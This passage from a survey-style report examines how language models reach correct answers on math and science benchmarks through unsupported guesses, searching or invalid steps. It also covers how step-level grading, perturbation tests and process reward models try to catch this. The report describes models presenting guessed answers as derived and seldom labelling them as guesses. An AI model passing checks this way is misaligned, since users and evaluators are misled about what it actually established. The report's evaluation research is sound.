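The detector flags 39% of solutions if half are hacked, and about 21% if 10% are hacked, which is more than double the true rate. It overcounts when the true rate is below about 30% and undercounts when it is above that. Most of the rates in the table of models are below 30%.

These error rates do not hold everywhere. A detector that wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions would have flagged about 100 of the 603 easy solutions even if none was hacked, but this one flagged about 13. It also cannot have wrongly flagged 17% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, because it flagged only 8.2% of them. The calculation therefore does not prove that the published rates are too high, but it shows that the detector's errors on the expert-labeled set cannot establish that those rates are too low.

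The researchers chose an expert-labeled set with unusually many solutions that an earlier automatic check had flagged, which also affects both error rates. Some are clean solutions that look suspicious, which raises the false-alarm rate, and others are easily spotted hacks, which raises the detection rate.

To address this problem, an appendix to the study takes the share of flagged solutions that the experts confirmed and the share of unflagged ones they considered hacked, then weights these by how often the earlier check flagged solutions in the full collection. This raises the estimated rate for the three panel models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

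This is better evidence of an undercount, but it relies heavily on the experts' labels for solutions that looked clean. In chemistry, the experts judged about 30% of those to be hacked, and their agreement with the automatic check was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). If they were too strict, the corrected rates are too high. The correction also covers all responses, not just those with correct answers. Hacking on hard problems is therefore plausibly more common than the detector's results indicate, but its estimates of 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers could be too high or too low.

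### Other measures of the gap

Three studies from 2025 measured how much a model's score falls when its reasoning must also be sound. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experienced competitors checked models' solutions to problems from 2025 competitions that normally grade only the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% when its argument also had to be valid, and OpenAI's o3's fell by almost 30%, although the two had similar final-answer accuracy. Flawed arguments were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

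*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap on MathOlympiadEval, a dataset of olympiad problems and model solutions. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B answered 80.1% of 146 problems correctly, but graduate students judged the reasoning sound on only 39.7%. None of the models' 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning, compared with about 54% of their correct answers to problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad. The students failed a solution for any calculation error as well as for guessing or circular reasoning, so the 40-point gap includes errors that did not affect the answer.

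The largest gaps come from IneqMath, a benchmark that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. The benchmark turns inequality proofs into questions with short answers. For example, instead of proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b, the solver must find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C cannot exceed 2, and a solver who then guesses that the inequality holds for C = 2 gets the right answer without proving it.

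Four model judges checked solutions for generalizing from examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and miscalculation. A fifth checked the answer, and a solution had to pass all five. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% on answers alone to 8.0% on all five checks, and Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% to 6.0%. On average, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% generalized from examples. The logical-gap judge matched human labels on 96% of the solutions used to test it, so faulty judging probably explains little of the difference. The question format probably explains more, because it makes the answer much easier to find than the proof.

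| Study | Model | Drop when reasoning must be sound | Who read the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | Experienced competitors |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3 | almost 30% | Experienced competitors |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 40.4 points | Graduate students |
| Sheng and colleagues | o1 | 54.5 points | Model judges |
| Sheng and colleagues | o3 | 16.0 points | Model judges |
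| Ren and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 10.1 points | Model judges |

A small drop can be misleading, because a model with few correct answers can lose only a few points when its reasoning is also graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point on IneqMath, but it had answered just 7% of the problems correctly, apparently because the 10,000-token limit cut it off.

The 2025 figures no longer describe what leading models can do. Developers have replaced those models several times, and even the 2026 study does not include models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The older studies are still useful evidence that the gap depends on the problems and can differ greatly between models with similar scores.

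### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to stronger models. The reasoning was still flawed in 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, and 4 of GPT-5's 29.

Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within three model families, using one outside judge for each family. The share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

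Unearned answers added more points to GPT-5.5's score (10.1) than to GPT-4.1's (4.4). As the earlier table shows, though, the detector flagged only 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers, compared with 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's percentage is high largely because it derived so few answers properly. It still got the right answer on about 5% of the problems it failed to solve properly, while GPT-5.5 did so on about 16%, so the stronger model seems to have been better at guessing.

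As a model learns to solve a set of problems, it needs to guess less, which is presumably why shortcuts are so rare on the easy problems. But on problems just beyond its ability, a better model can make better guesses. The gap on a particular benchmark should therefore shrink over time, but it can reappear on a new, harder benchmark.

Training also affects how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained one copy of their small model on final answers and another on scores for the whole solution. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the first copy got the right answer at least once on about 58% of problems, but a model judge found a sound solution on only 26.7%. For the second copy, the figures were about 84% and 62.6%. Miracle steps fell by 71%, but errors that did not affect the answer became more common, perhaps because the solutions were longer.

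The gap between a model's final-answer accuracy and the validity of its reasoning also depends on the kind of argument a test requires. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 wrote fewer valid solutions than o4-mini despite similar final-answer accuracy. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that o3 did better on short proofs in formal logic, scoring 22% on one task to o4-mini's 6%. They also found that even the best models often wrote invalid steps that the same models rejected when given those steps in isolation.

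### Changing the problem instead of reading the steps

Testing a solver on altered versions of a problem can expose some faulty methods without anyone reading the solutions. Suppose a solver finds the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 by taking half the product of the two shorter sides. This gives 6, which is correct because the triangle has a right angle. The method also works for sides 5, 12 and 13. But for sides 5, 5 and 6, it gives 12.5 instead of 12. This error shows that the solver applied the rule without checking for a right angle.

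*MATH-Perturb* (2025) uses both kinds of change. Its original problems come from the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025). The simple alterations keep the original method, while the hard ones look similar but require a different method. A model that has memorized a method will pass the simple version and fail the hard one. But the hard versions also demand more skill, so a lower score on them does not by itself show that a model had been matching patterns.

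The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which made 50 variants of each of 100 grade-school problems by changing names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants, and the paper described this as a sign that they lacked genuine reasoning. In another version, adding one clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

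The result for changed names and numbers has not replicated well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, and controlling for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. Some models had apparently struggled with arithmetic rather than with unfamiliar wording. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the added clauses. All their models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

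A 2026 successor, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applies 13 changes to the text of AIME problems. The strongest models handled most of them well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), three smaller open-weight models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems after trivial edits such as replacing "$5" with "5 dollars".

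Altered-problem tests are best at detecting memorized answers and methods. They are much worse at detecting search and extrapolation, which can produce correct answers on every variant. For example, a model can extrapolate from a few cases that the first n odd numbers sum to n², without proving it. Passing an altered-problem test therefore shows that a method works beyond the original problem, but not that the model can justify it.

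### Are search and educated guessing legitimate?

Mathematicians and scientists also guess, try examples and search by computer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call shortcuts invaluable in practice but say that they can confound a test of reasoning. For example, a model can settle some graph-coloring questions at once by using the theorem that two colors are enough if and only if the graph has no odd-length cycle. The result is correct and well founded, but it reflects the model's knowledge more than its reasoning ability.

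Ren and colleagues accept exhaustive search and valid alternative methods, but one of their examples shows how hard it is to distinguish these from hacks. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes were near the number's sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby integers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. They classify this as a hack because the search replaced the derivation that the problem was supposed to require.

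But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so if the six numbers are prime and their product matches, that proves they are the answer. The same applies to the paper's introductory example, in which a model solves a quadratic equation by trying values. A quadratic has at most two roots, so two different numbers that satisfy it exactly are all of them.

These cases differ from the thallium salt and the golden-ratio sequence, where the model's checks left other answers open. The study's definition covers both unexpected methods and unsupported answers, and the objection is much stronger for the unexpected methods. The study's standard prompt did not forbid searching, and whether a model should have searched depends on what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. But a reader can judge whether an argument rules out other answers from the problem and the solution alone. Reporting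 the two separately would be more useful to readers who do not care how a model finds an answer as long as it can show that the answer is right.

Even an unsupported guess can be useful if it is labeled as a guess, since the user then knows to check it. Models seldom add such a label without prompting. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

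## How step grades are defined and combined into a score

Most of the studies in the previous section label a whole solution as sound or flawed. Grading the steps gives more detail, but it requires first deciding what counts as a step, what a step must do to pass, and how much one failure lowers the score. The 16/64 solution can get zero or full marks depending only on these decisions.

### Cutting the text into steps

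Models do not reliably mark where a step ends, so a program usually has to find the boundaries. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most studies split the text at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule but notes that there is little direct evidence about how well such rules work.

If each paragraph counts as a step and the score is the share of steps that are correct, the same mathematics can get different scores depending on how the solver divides it into paragraphs. Suppose a solver adds 16/64 + 1/2 and reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, which is an invalid method. If the solver writes everything in one paragraph, the only step contains an error and the score is 0%. If the solver uses three paragraphs (cancel the sixes, rewrite 1/2 as 2/4, add), two of the three steps are correct and the score is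 67%. If the solver spreads the addition over three paragraphs, four of the five steps are correct and the score is 80%.

Real models also differ in layout. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) prompted models to put each step on its own line but split their responses at blank lines, so a response that followed the instruction exactly counted as a single step. The study excluded responses with fewer than two steps, which removed no problems for some models but 14% of the grade-school problems for a Mistral model.

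Dividing a response into smaller steps also gives a strict grader more chances to find fault. *RFEval* (2026) measures whether a response keeps a consistent position, not whether its reasoning is valid. One model scored 58.46% when the benchmark compared only the trace, the explanation and the answer, and 30.70% when every pair of neighboring steps had to be consistent.

Splitting a reasoning trace at every single line break often produces fragments. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) merges them by looking for words that tend to open a new step. But "therefore" is common in traces from DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen3 and less common in those from GPT-OSS, so a word list that works for one model family may not work for another.

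A language model can also place the boundaries. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to re-cut every solution into steps. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded solutions whose final answer had changed. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this method for long traces because the model cuts them differently on each run and may rewrite them. Instead, it cuts only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, which avoids splitting code and multi-line algebra.

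### What a step has to do to pass

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four groups. The failing steps below are invented, apart from the cancellation.

| Criterion | A step passes if | Failing step for 16/64 + 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | it agrees with the problem and with known facts | "We have to add 16/46 and 1/2" |
| Validity | it contains no logical or calculation error | "Cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4" |
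| Coherence | earlier steps supply what it uses | "Now add the 2/4", before any step has mentioned 2/4 |
| Utility | it helps to reach the correct answer | "Note that 64 is a perfect square" |

A step can pass on one criterion and fail on another. Cancelling the sixes is invalid, but it is useful because it leads to the right answer. Researchers often define utility as the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given point. They estimate it without human labels by having a model complete the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. After the cancellation the solver has the correct value, 1/4, so most completions would end in 3/4 and the invalid step would get a high grade.

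Coherence is the most subjective criterion, because people disagree about what a reader needs to be told. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a statement that a part of a thing is present in that thing, which one dataset labels a necessary step in an argument and another labels unnecessary.

Step-level grading needs a rule for missing arguments. The instructions for *ProcessBench* count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, alongside wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts. Under that rule, if a solver checks 2^n = n² only up to n = 10 and then states the answer, the step that states the answer is an error, even though the answer is correct.

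### Steps that build on an earlier mistake

Suppose a solver calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, then correctly works out that 5x = 10. The second step follows from the first but is false. Researchers have handled this in several ways:

- **Stop at the first error.** *ProcessBench* records only where the first error occurs, because the correctness of later steps is debatable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes everything after it.
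- **Fail every step that depends on the error.** *PRISM* (2026) does this, and it accepts a solution only if every step and the final answer pass.
- **Fail a step only if it uses the error to get further.** In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a step that merely restates the current position can pass, while one that uses the false claim to eliminate an option fails.
- **Allow recovery.** Under the rules of *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step that builds on a mistake is wrong, but one that corrects it or begins a sound new approach is right.

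The last rule suits reasoning traces, because stopping at the first error would discard any later correction.

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish native errors, which are mistakes within a step, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on a faulty one. A language model first lists each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and their premises and marks any otherwise correct step with a faulty premise as an accumulation error. Checking steps against their premises instead of the whole preceding text improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

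In the 16/64 solution, the cancellation is a native error and rewriting 1/2 as 2/4 is correct. The addition depends on both steps, so the faulty cancellation makes it an accumulation error, even though 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 and 16/64 = 1/4 are both true. A grader who checks whether a step's inputs are true would pass the addition, but one who checks whether the solver had established them would fail it.

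### Formulas for combining the grades

Let a solution have N steps with grades r₁ to r_N, each between 0 (wrong) and 1 (right), and let t be the position of the first wrong step. Let a checklist have M milestones, intermediate results that a solution should contain, of which the solution reaches m. For the 16/64 problem, the milestones are 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. The two right-hand columns show the faulty solution's score if the final addition counts as right and if it counts as wrong.

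| Rule | Formula | Addition right (0, 1, 1) | Addition wrong (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_N) / N | 67% | 33% |
| Minimum | smallest rᵢ | 0% | 0% |
| Product | r₁ × … × r_N | 0% | 0% |
| Last step | r_N | 100% | 0% |
| First error | (t − 1) / N, or 1 if there is none | 0% | 0% |
| Milestones reached | m / M | 100% | 100% |
| HCRS (explained below) | base score minus two penalties | 17% | 0% |

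The usual argument for the minimum is that one error invalidates a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses it for that reason, although the mean did slightly better at picking solutions with correct answers. The mean suits a teacher who wants to give partial credit, but a fatal error barely lowers the score of a long solution, by only 2.5% if one step in 40 is wrong.

The right formula also depends on what a step's grade means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that using the product or the minimum is reasonable when each grade is the probability that the step is correct. If each grade is instead the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, the last grade already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the grades counts the same information repeatedly.

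With grades between 0 and 1, the product also favors short solutions. Ten steps graded 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while twenty have a product of 0.36. The geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product, is 0.95 in both cases. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the two rules by using each to select one of 32 solutions to the same question, with identical grades from a trained scorer. The rules selected different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school questions and 216 of 500 MATH questions, but their final-answer accuracy barely differed. Both selected 447 correct answers on the first set, and on the second the product selected 372 and the geometric mean 369.

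Zheng also deleted a necessary step from one of the solutions and had the scorer grade that solution again. Across seven scorers and two datasets, the deletion changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product can rise even though the argument is now incomplete. For the Qwen scorer, the difference was only one or two points and not statistically significant.

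### Milestones and valid alternative routes

Counting milestones avoids some of the problems with cutting a solution into steps, because the total no longer depends on how many steps the solver wrote. But it gives credit for results however the solver got them, so the 16/64 solution gets full marks. If a stricter checklist required the solver to divide the top and bottom by 16, the score would fall to 67%.

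A checklist can also give a correct solution a low score. A solver who rewrites 1/2 as 32/64, adds to get 48/64 and simplifies to 3/4 has made no mistake, but reaches only the last of the three milestones and scores 33%. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out, most reasoning problems have many possible solution paths. A grader can allow for this by accepting any equivalent result, but then has to decide what is equivalent, which can be as hard as grading the solution without a checklist.

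*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both points, using a benchmark of 150 problems, each with a human-written list of 2 to 10 necessary assertions. Gemini 3 Pro judged the steps of solutions by 14 models, once with this list and once with only the correct final answer. Its scores agreed better with those of human annotators without the list (weighted kappa of 0.61) than with it (0.44). The team suggests that a judge without the list is more likely to accept valid alternative approaches. The result is especially striking because the annotators' own marking scheme gave up to 7 of 10 points for covering the listed steps.

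### HCRS, a score that penalizes early errors

The same benchmark introduced the Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score, or HCRS. It starts from a mean on a scale of 0 to 10 and subtracts two penalties:

HCRS = max(0, base score − length penalty − first-error penalty)

- The base score is 10 times the share of steps that the judge accepts.
- The length penalty is 4re^r, where r is the difference between the number of steps in the solution and in the reference list, divided by the number in the list. It is 1.5 times as large for solutions that are too short, and never more than 3 points.
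- The first-error penalty is 5 × (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max), and is zero if there is no error or if the first one comes after step 25.

H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards at the steps so far. The hazard at a step is the rate at which solutions that were correct until then go wrong there. H starts at zero, so the score drops by the full 5 points for an error in the first step and by less for later errors.

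The 16/64 solution has a three-step reference, so two accepted steps give it a base score of 6.67. With no length penalty and a first-error penalty of 5, it scores 1.67 out of 10. If the addition is also rejected, the base score is 3.33 and the final score is 0. These scores assume that the judge rejects the cancellation. A judge that checked only whether the step contains the expected 1/4 would accept it and give the solution 10.

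The length penalty again makes the score depend on how a solution is split into steps. A flawless solution that takes four steps where the reference has three loses 1.9 points, and one that takes two steps loses nearly 3. The reduced penalty for late errors is also debatable. It makes sense as partial credit, but a proof that fails at its last step does not establish its conclusion.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* also reports a holistic score, which is 70% HCRS and 30% final answer. The average holistic score was 4.36 and the highest was 5.14. The paper contrasts the 4.36 average with the 5.8 out of 10 that the best model got on final answers alone, so it compares an average with a best score. Of the 2,100 solutions, 996 had correct answers, which is an average final-answer score of 4.7 out of 10. The difference between final-answer and holistic scores is therefore about 0.4 points for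 the averages and 0.7 for the best scores. Neither difference measures the gap between answers and reasoning, because the holistic score gives partial credit to solutions with wrong answers.

Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) had an HCRS of 3 or less. The team calls these "lucky guesses", and the 16/64 solution would be one of them. But a solution with a rejected first step and the maximum length penalty loses 8 points for those two faults alone, so it scores below 2 even if every other step is sound. Someone would have to read the 66 solutions to find out how many were guesses.

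### How small grading errors compound

Rules that fail a solution for any wrong step are unforgiving of the grader's own mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects a sound step with probability e, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects a sound solution of N steps is

1 − (1 − e)^N

With e = 1% and N = 40, this is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

| Sound steps wrongly rejected | 5 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
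|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

To reject fewer than 5% of sound 40-step solutions, the grader could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 780. If the score were the mean of the step grades, the same 1% error rate would lower a sound solution's score by 1% on average.

This calculation simplifies by treating a grader's errors as independent. If the errors cluster in a few solutions, such as those with unfamiliar notation, the grader rejects fewer sound solutions than the table shows. The calculation still shows why a grader's accuracy on single steps can be misleading. It also shows that a strict rule penalizes models that write more steps. With a 1% grader error rate, a model that always reasons soundly would score 90% if it wrote 10 steps per problem and 67% if it wrote 40.

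### Solving every part but not the whole

Adding up milestones assumes that a model that can solve each part of a problem can solve the whole problem. Wang and colleagues tested this on 354 mathematics problems in September 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking divided each problem into milestones that a model could attempt separately. It left out the final step that combines them, because the result of that step is the answer to the problem. Six models attempted each milestone separately. They also attempted the whole problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the list plus the correct answer to every milestone. Each model had eight attempts at each task and passed if at least one was successful.

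The table gives results for four of the models. The other two were further-trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model | Single milestones solved | Whole problem solved without help | Solved with or without help | Every milestone solved, but never the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87% | 40.4% | 51.7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 93% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 48% |
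| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 14.7% | 35.6% | 48% |

Qwen3-8B-Base and gpt-oss-20b scored equally on individual milestones, but gpt-oss-20b solved more than twice as many whole problems without help. On a third to a half of the problems, a model solved every milestone but never the whole problem, even when given all the milestone answers.

The last column overstates how often models fail to combine results they have. The team chose problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed in an earlier test despite solving their parts, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary benchmarks. A model-based review attributed 22% to 29% of these failures to the answer checker or the answer format, and the remaining failures make up 24% to 37% of all problems. Some lists of milestones also omitted a connecting step. The team retested 18 problems that it had classed as genuine failures to combine results. Given the milestone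 answers, Qwen3-8B, a different 8-billion-parameter model, solved 16 of them at least once.

Some failures remain after these corrections. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both milestone answers, it still failed the whole problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts. Qwen3-8B would get full marks on a checklist containing only those two milestones. A grader reading its written solution could still see where it went wrong if combining the milestone results counts as a step.

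## Automatic metrics and trained models that score steps

The rules for combining step grades apply once the steps have been graded. Software can cheaply grade every step of every response in one of three ways.

| Approach | Input | Computation | Output | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and entailment metrics | The steps, plus the problem or a reference solution | Compares the meanings of sentences | A similarity score or a probability of contradiction | Fluent wrong steps score well |
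| Probability metrics | The probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens | Measures how they shift between steps | A series of distances | Confident errors look normal |
| Process reward models | The problem and the steps | Runs a neural network trained on labeled steps | A score for each step | Unfamiliar errors go unnoticed |

### Similarity and entailment

*ROSCOE* (2022) is an early suite of metrics for step-by-step reasoning. Many of them use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate a solution's reasoning alignment, the program finds the most similar reference step for each step of the solution, rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1, and averages:

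alignment = average over steps i of [1 + largest cos(step i, reference step j)] / 2

Suppose the reference solution contains "Divide the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 to get 1/4". The invalid step "Cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4" has the same numbers and nearly the same subject, so it should score well. The valid route through 32/64 could score lower, because no reference step resembles it.

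Entailment models estimate whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ROSCOE uses one to look for steps that contradict the problem or an earlier step. ReCEval, which Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether a step's conclusion follows from its premises, and separately measures how much the step helps to predict the answer. None of these checks needs a reference solution. But reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes contradicts nothing, since the fractions are equal, and it makes the answer easier to predict. Only the check on premises could catch the error, and it may miss it because standard entailment models learned mainly from everyday sentences.

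Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, tested an entailment rule on grade-school problems, counting a step as correct if it matched a reference step in meaning. The rule agreed with human labels on 61.3% of steps when it used a small entailment model and 75.6% when it used a 13-billion-parameter one.

### The model's own probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *EvalQReason*, averaged these probabilities over all the tokens in a step and measured how far the average moved from one step to the next. One of their five measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

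D(p, q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p and q are the averages for two neighboring steps. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a shift from 90/10 to 80/20 gives a divergence of 0.04, and a shift from 90/10 to 50/50 gives 0.37. On the easiest third of a set of AIME problems, the divergence was about 4 to 6 for solutions with correct answers and 6 to 10 for the others.

The team then trained classifiers to use these measures to predict whether the final answer was correct. The best classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88 on MATH problems, but only 0.70 on medical exam questions, where the measures barely differed between right and wrong answers.

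Predicting whether an answer is correct adds little when a benchmark has an answer key. The classifier also can't identify correct answers reached through invalid steps, because it learns to treat them as good examples. Averaging token scores over a step hides small mistakes, because one wrong digit in a 50-token step contributes only a fiftieth of the average.

Solution length may explain part of the result. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH solutions were correct 60% of the time when they had six steps or fewer, and 31% of the time when they had 11 or more, so a classifier that reads the whole series could do fairly well by counting steps. Some test sets were also very small. Qwen2.5-7B gave only 33 correct answers on AIME, and the reported F1 of 0.86, accuracy of 96% and balanced accuracy of 98% fit a test set of 24 solutions, three of them correct.

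Freja and colleagues used only models with about 7 billion parameters. The method needs probabilities for the full vocabulary, which developers of closed models do not provide. They compare their score of 0.88 with 0.796 for an earlier trained scorer and about 0.5 for ROSCOE's embedding metrics. But the comparison mixes tasks, since one of the figures matches a score for locating the first wrong step.

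### Process reward models and human labels

A process reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer. It takes the problem and the solution as input, and at the end of each step it outputs a score instead of a next word. The meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the model.

The best-known human labels are the 800,000 in PRM800K, a dataset released by Lightman and colleagues. One model wrote all the solutions. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the team used its latest process reward model to find the most convincing solutions with wrong answers, and sent those to the labelers. This focuses human effort on errors that the scorer misses, but it presumably leaves few examples of flawed reasoning with a correct answer, which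 are the cases that exact-match scoring gets wrong.

Some of the labels are neutral, which let the team decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. ReasonEval, a scorer by Xia and colleagues, uses the three labels to separate two qualities. It estimates the probability that a step is positive, neutral or negative, and then calculates

validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)
redundancy = P(neutral)

For example, "Note that 64 is a perfect square" might get probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Its validity is then 0.95 and its redundancy 0.85, so the step is true but unnecessary. A grader using a single score would have to rate it as either good or bad.

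### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang and colleagues replaced human labelers with a sampling method that estimates each step's utility. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from that step. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one completion does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a $40 shirt is 25% off and a coupon takes off another $5, so the price is $25. A solution begins, "25% of 40 is 8, so the sale price is $32," but 25% of 40 is 10. Of eight completions, three carry on from $32 and answer $27, while five recalculate the discount and answer $25. The invalid step gets a soft label of 5/8, or 0.63, and a hard label of 1. Conversely, a valid step can get a 0 if the rest of the problem is so hard for the completer that all eight completions fail.

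As with Pass@k, if each completion succeeds independently with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Chance that one completion succeeds (q) | 4 completions | 8 completions | 32 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 99.9% |

Adding completions makes a hard label more likely to be right for a valid step, but also more likely to be wrong for an invalid one. Wang and colleagues saw this in practice. With four completions, their hard labels matched human labels on 86% of 160 grade-school math steps, and accuracy fell as they added more. Soft labels become more precise with more completions, but they estimate the completer's chance of success rather than the step's validity, so a valid step and an invalid one get the same label if the completer succeeds equally often from both.

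Better completers do not remove the problem, because they can also repair more errors. *Beyond the First Error* points out that when models reflect on and correct their own work, a wrong step is more likely to get a good label.

Outside mathematics, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that human checkers left 404 of 450 sampled labels unchanged. The checkers reviewed existing labels instead of assigning new ones, which may have raised agreement.

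### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench is the standard test of these scorers. A grader reads a solution and must either name the first wrong step or accept the whole solution. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which the benchmark calls F1 although it does not use precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on sound) / (sum of the two)

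A grader that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0. On the hardest of the four problem sets, a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 73.0% of sound solutions but located only 14.2% of errors, so its F1 was 23.8.

Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed. On the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in only 48% of the flawed solutions that remained.

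In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba compared sources of training labels. The team also used each scorer to choose one of eight solutions to a problem, then checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
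| A language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them. They did not help with choosing answers, and no scorer beat a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). On olympiad problems, the scorer with Qwen's sampled labels located 12.7% of errors and accepted only 41.3% of sound solutions, so it made both mistakes the shirt example would suggest.

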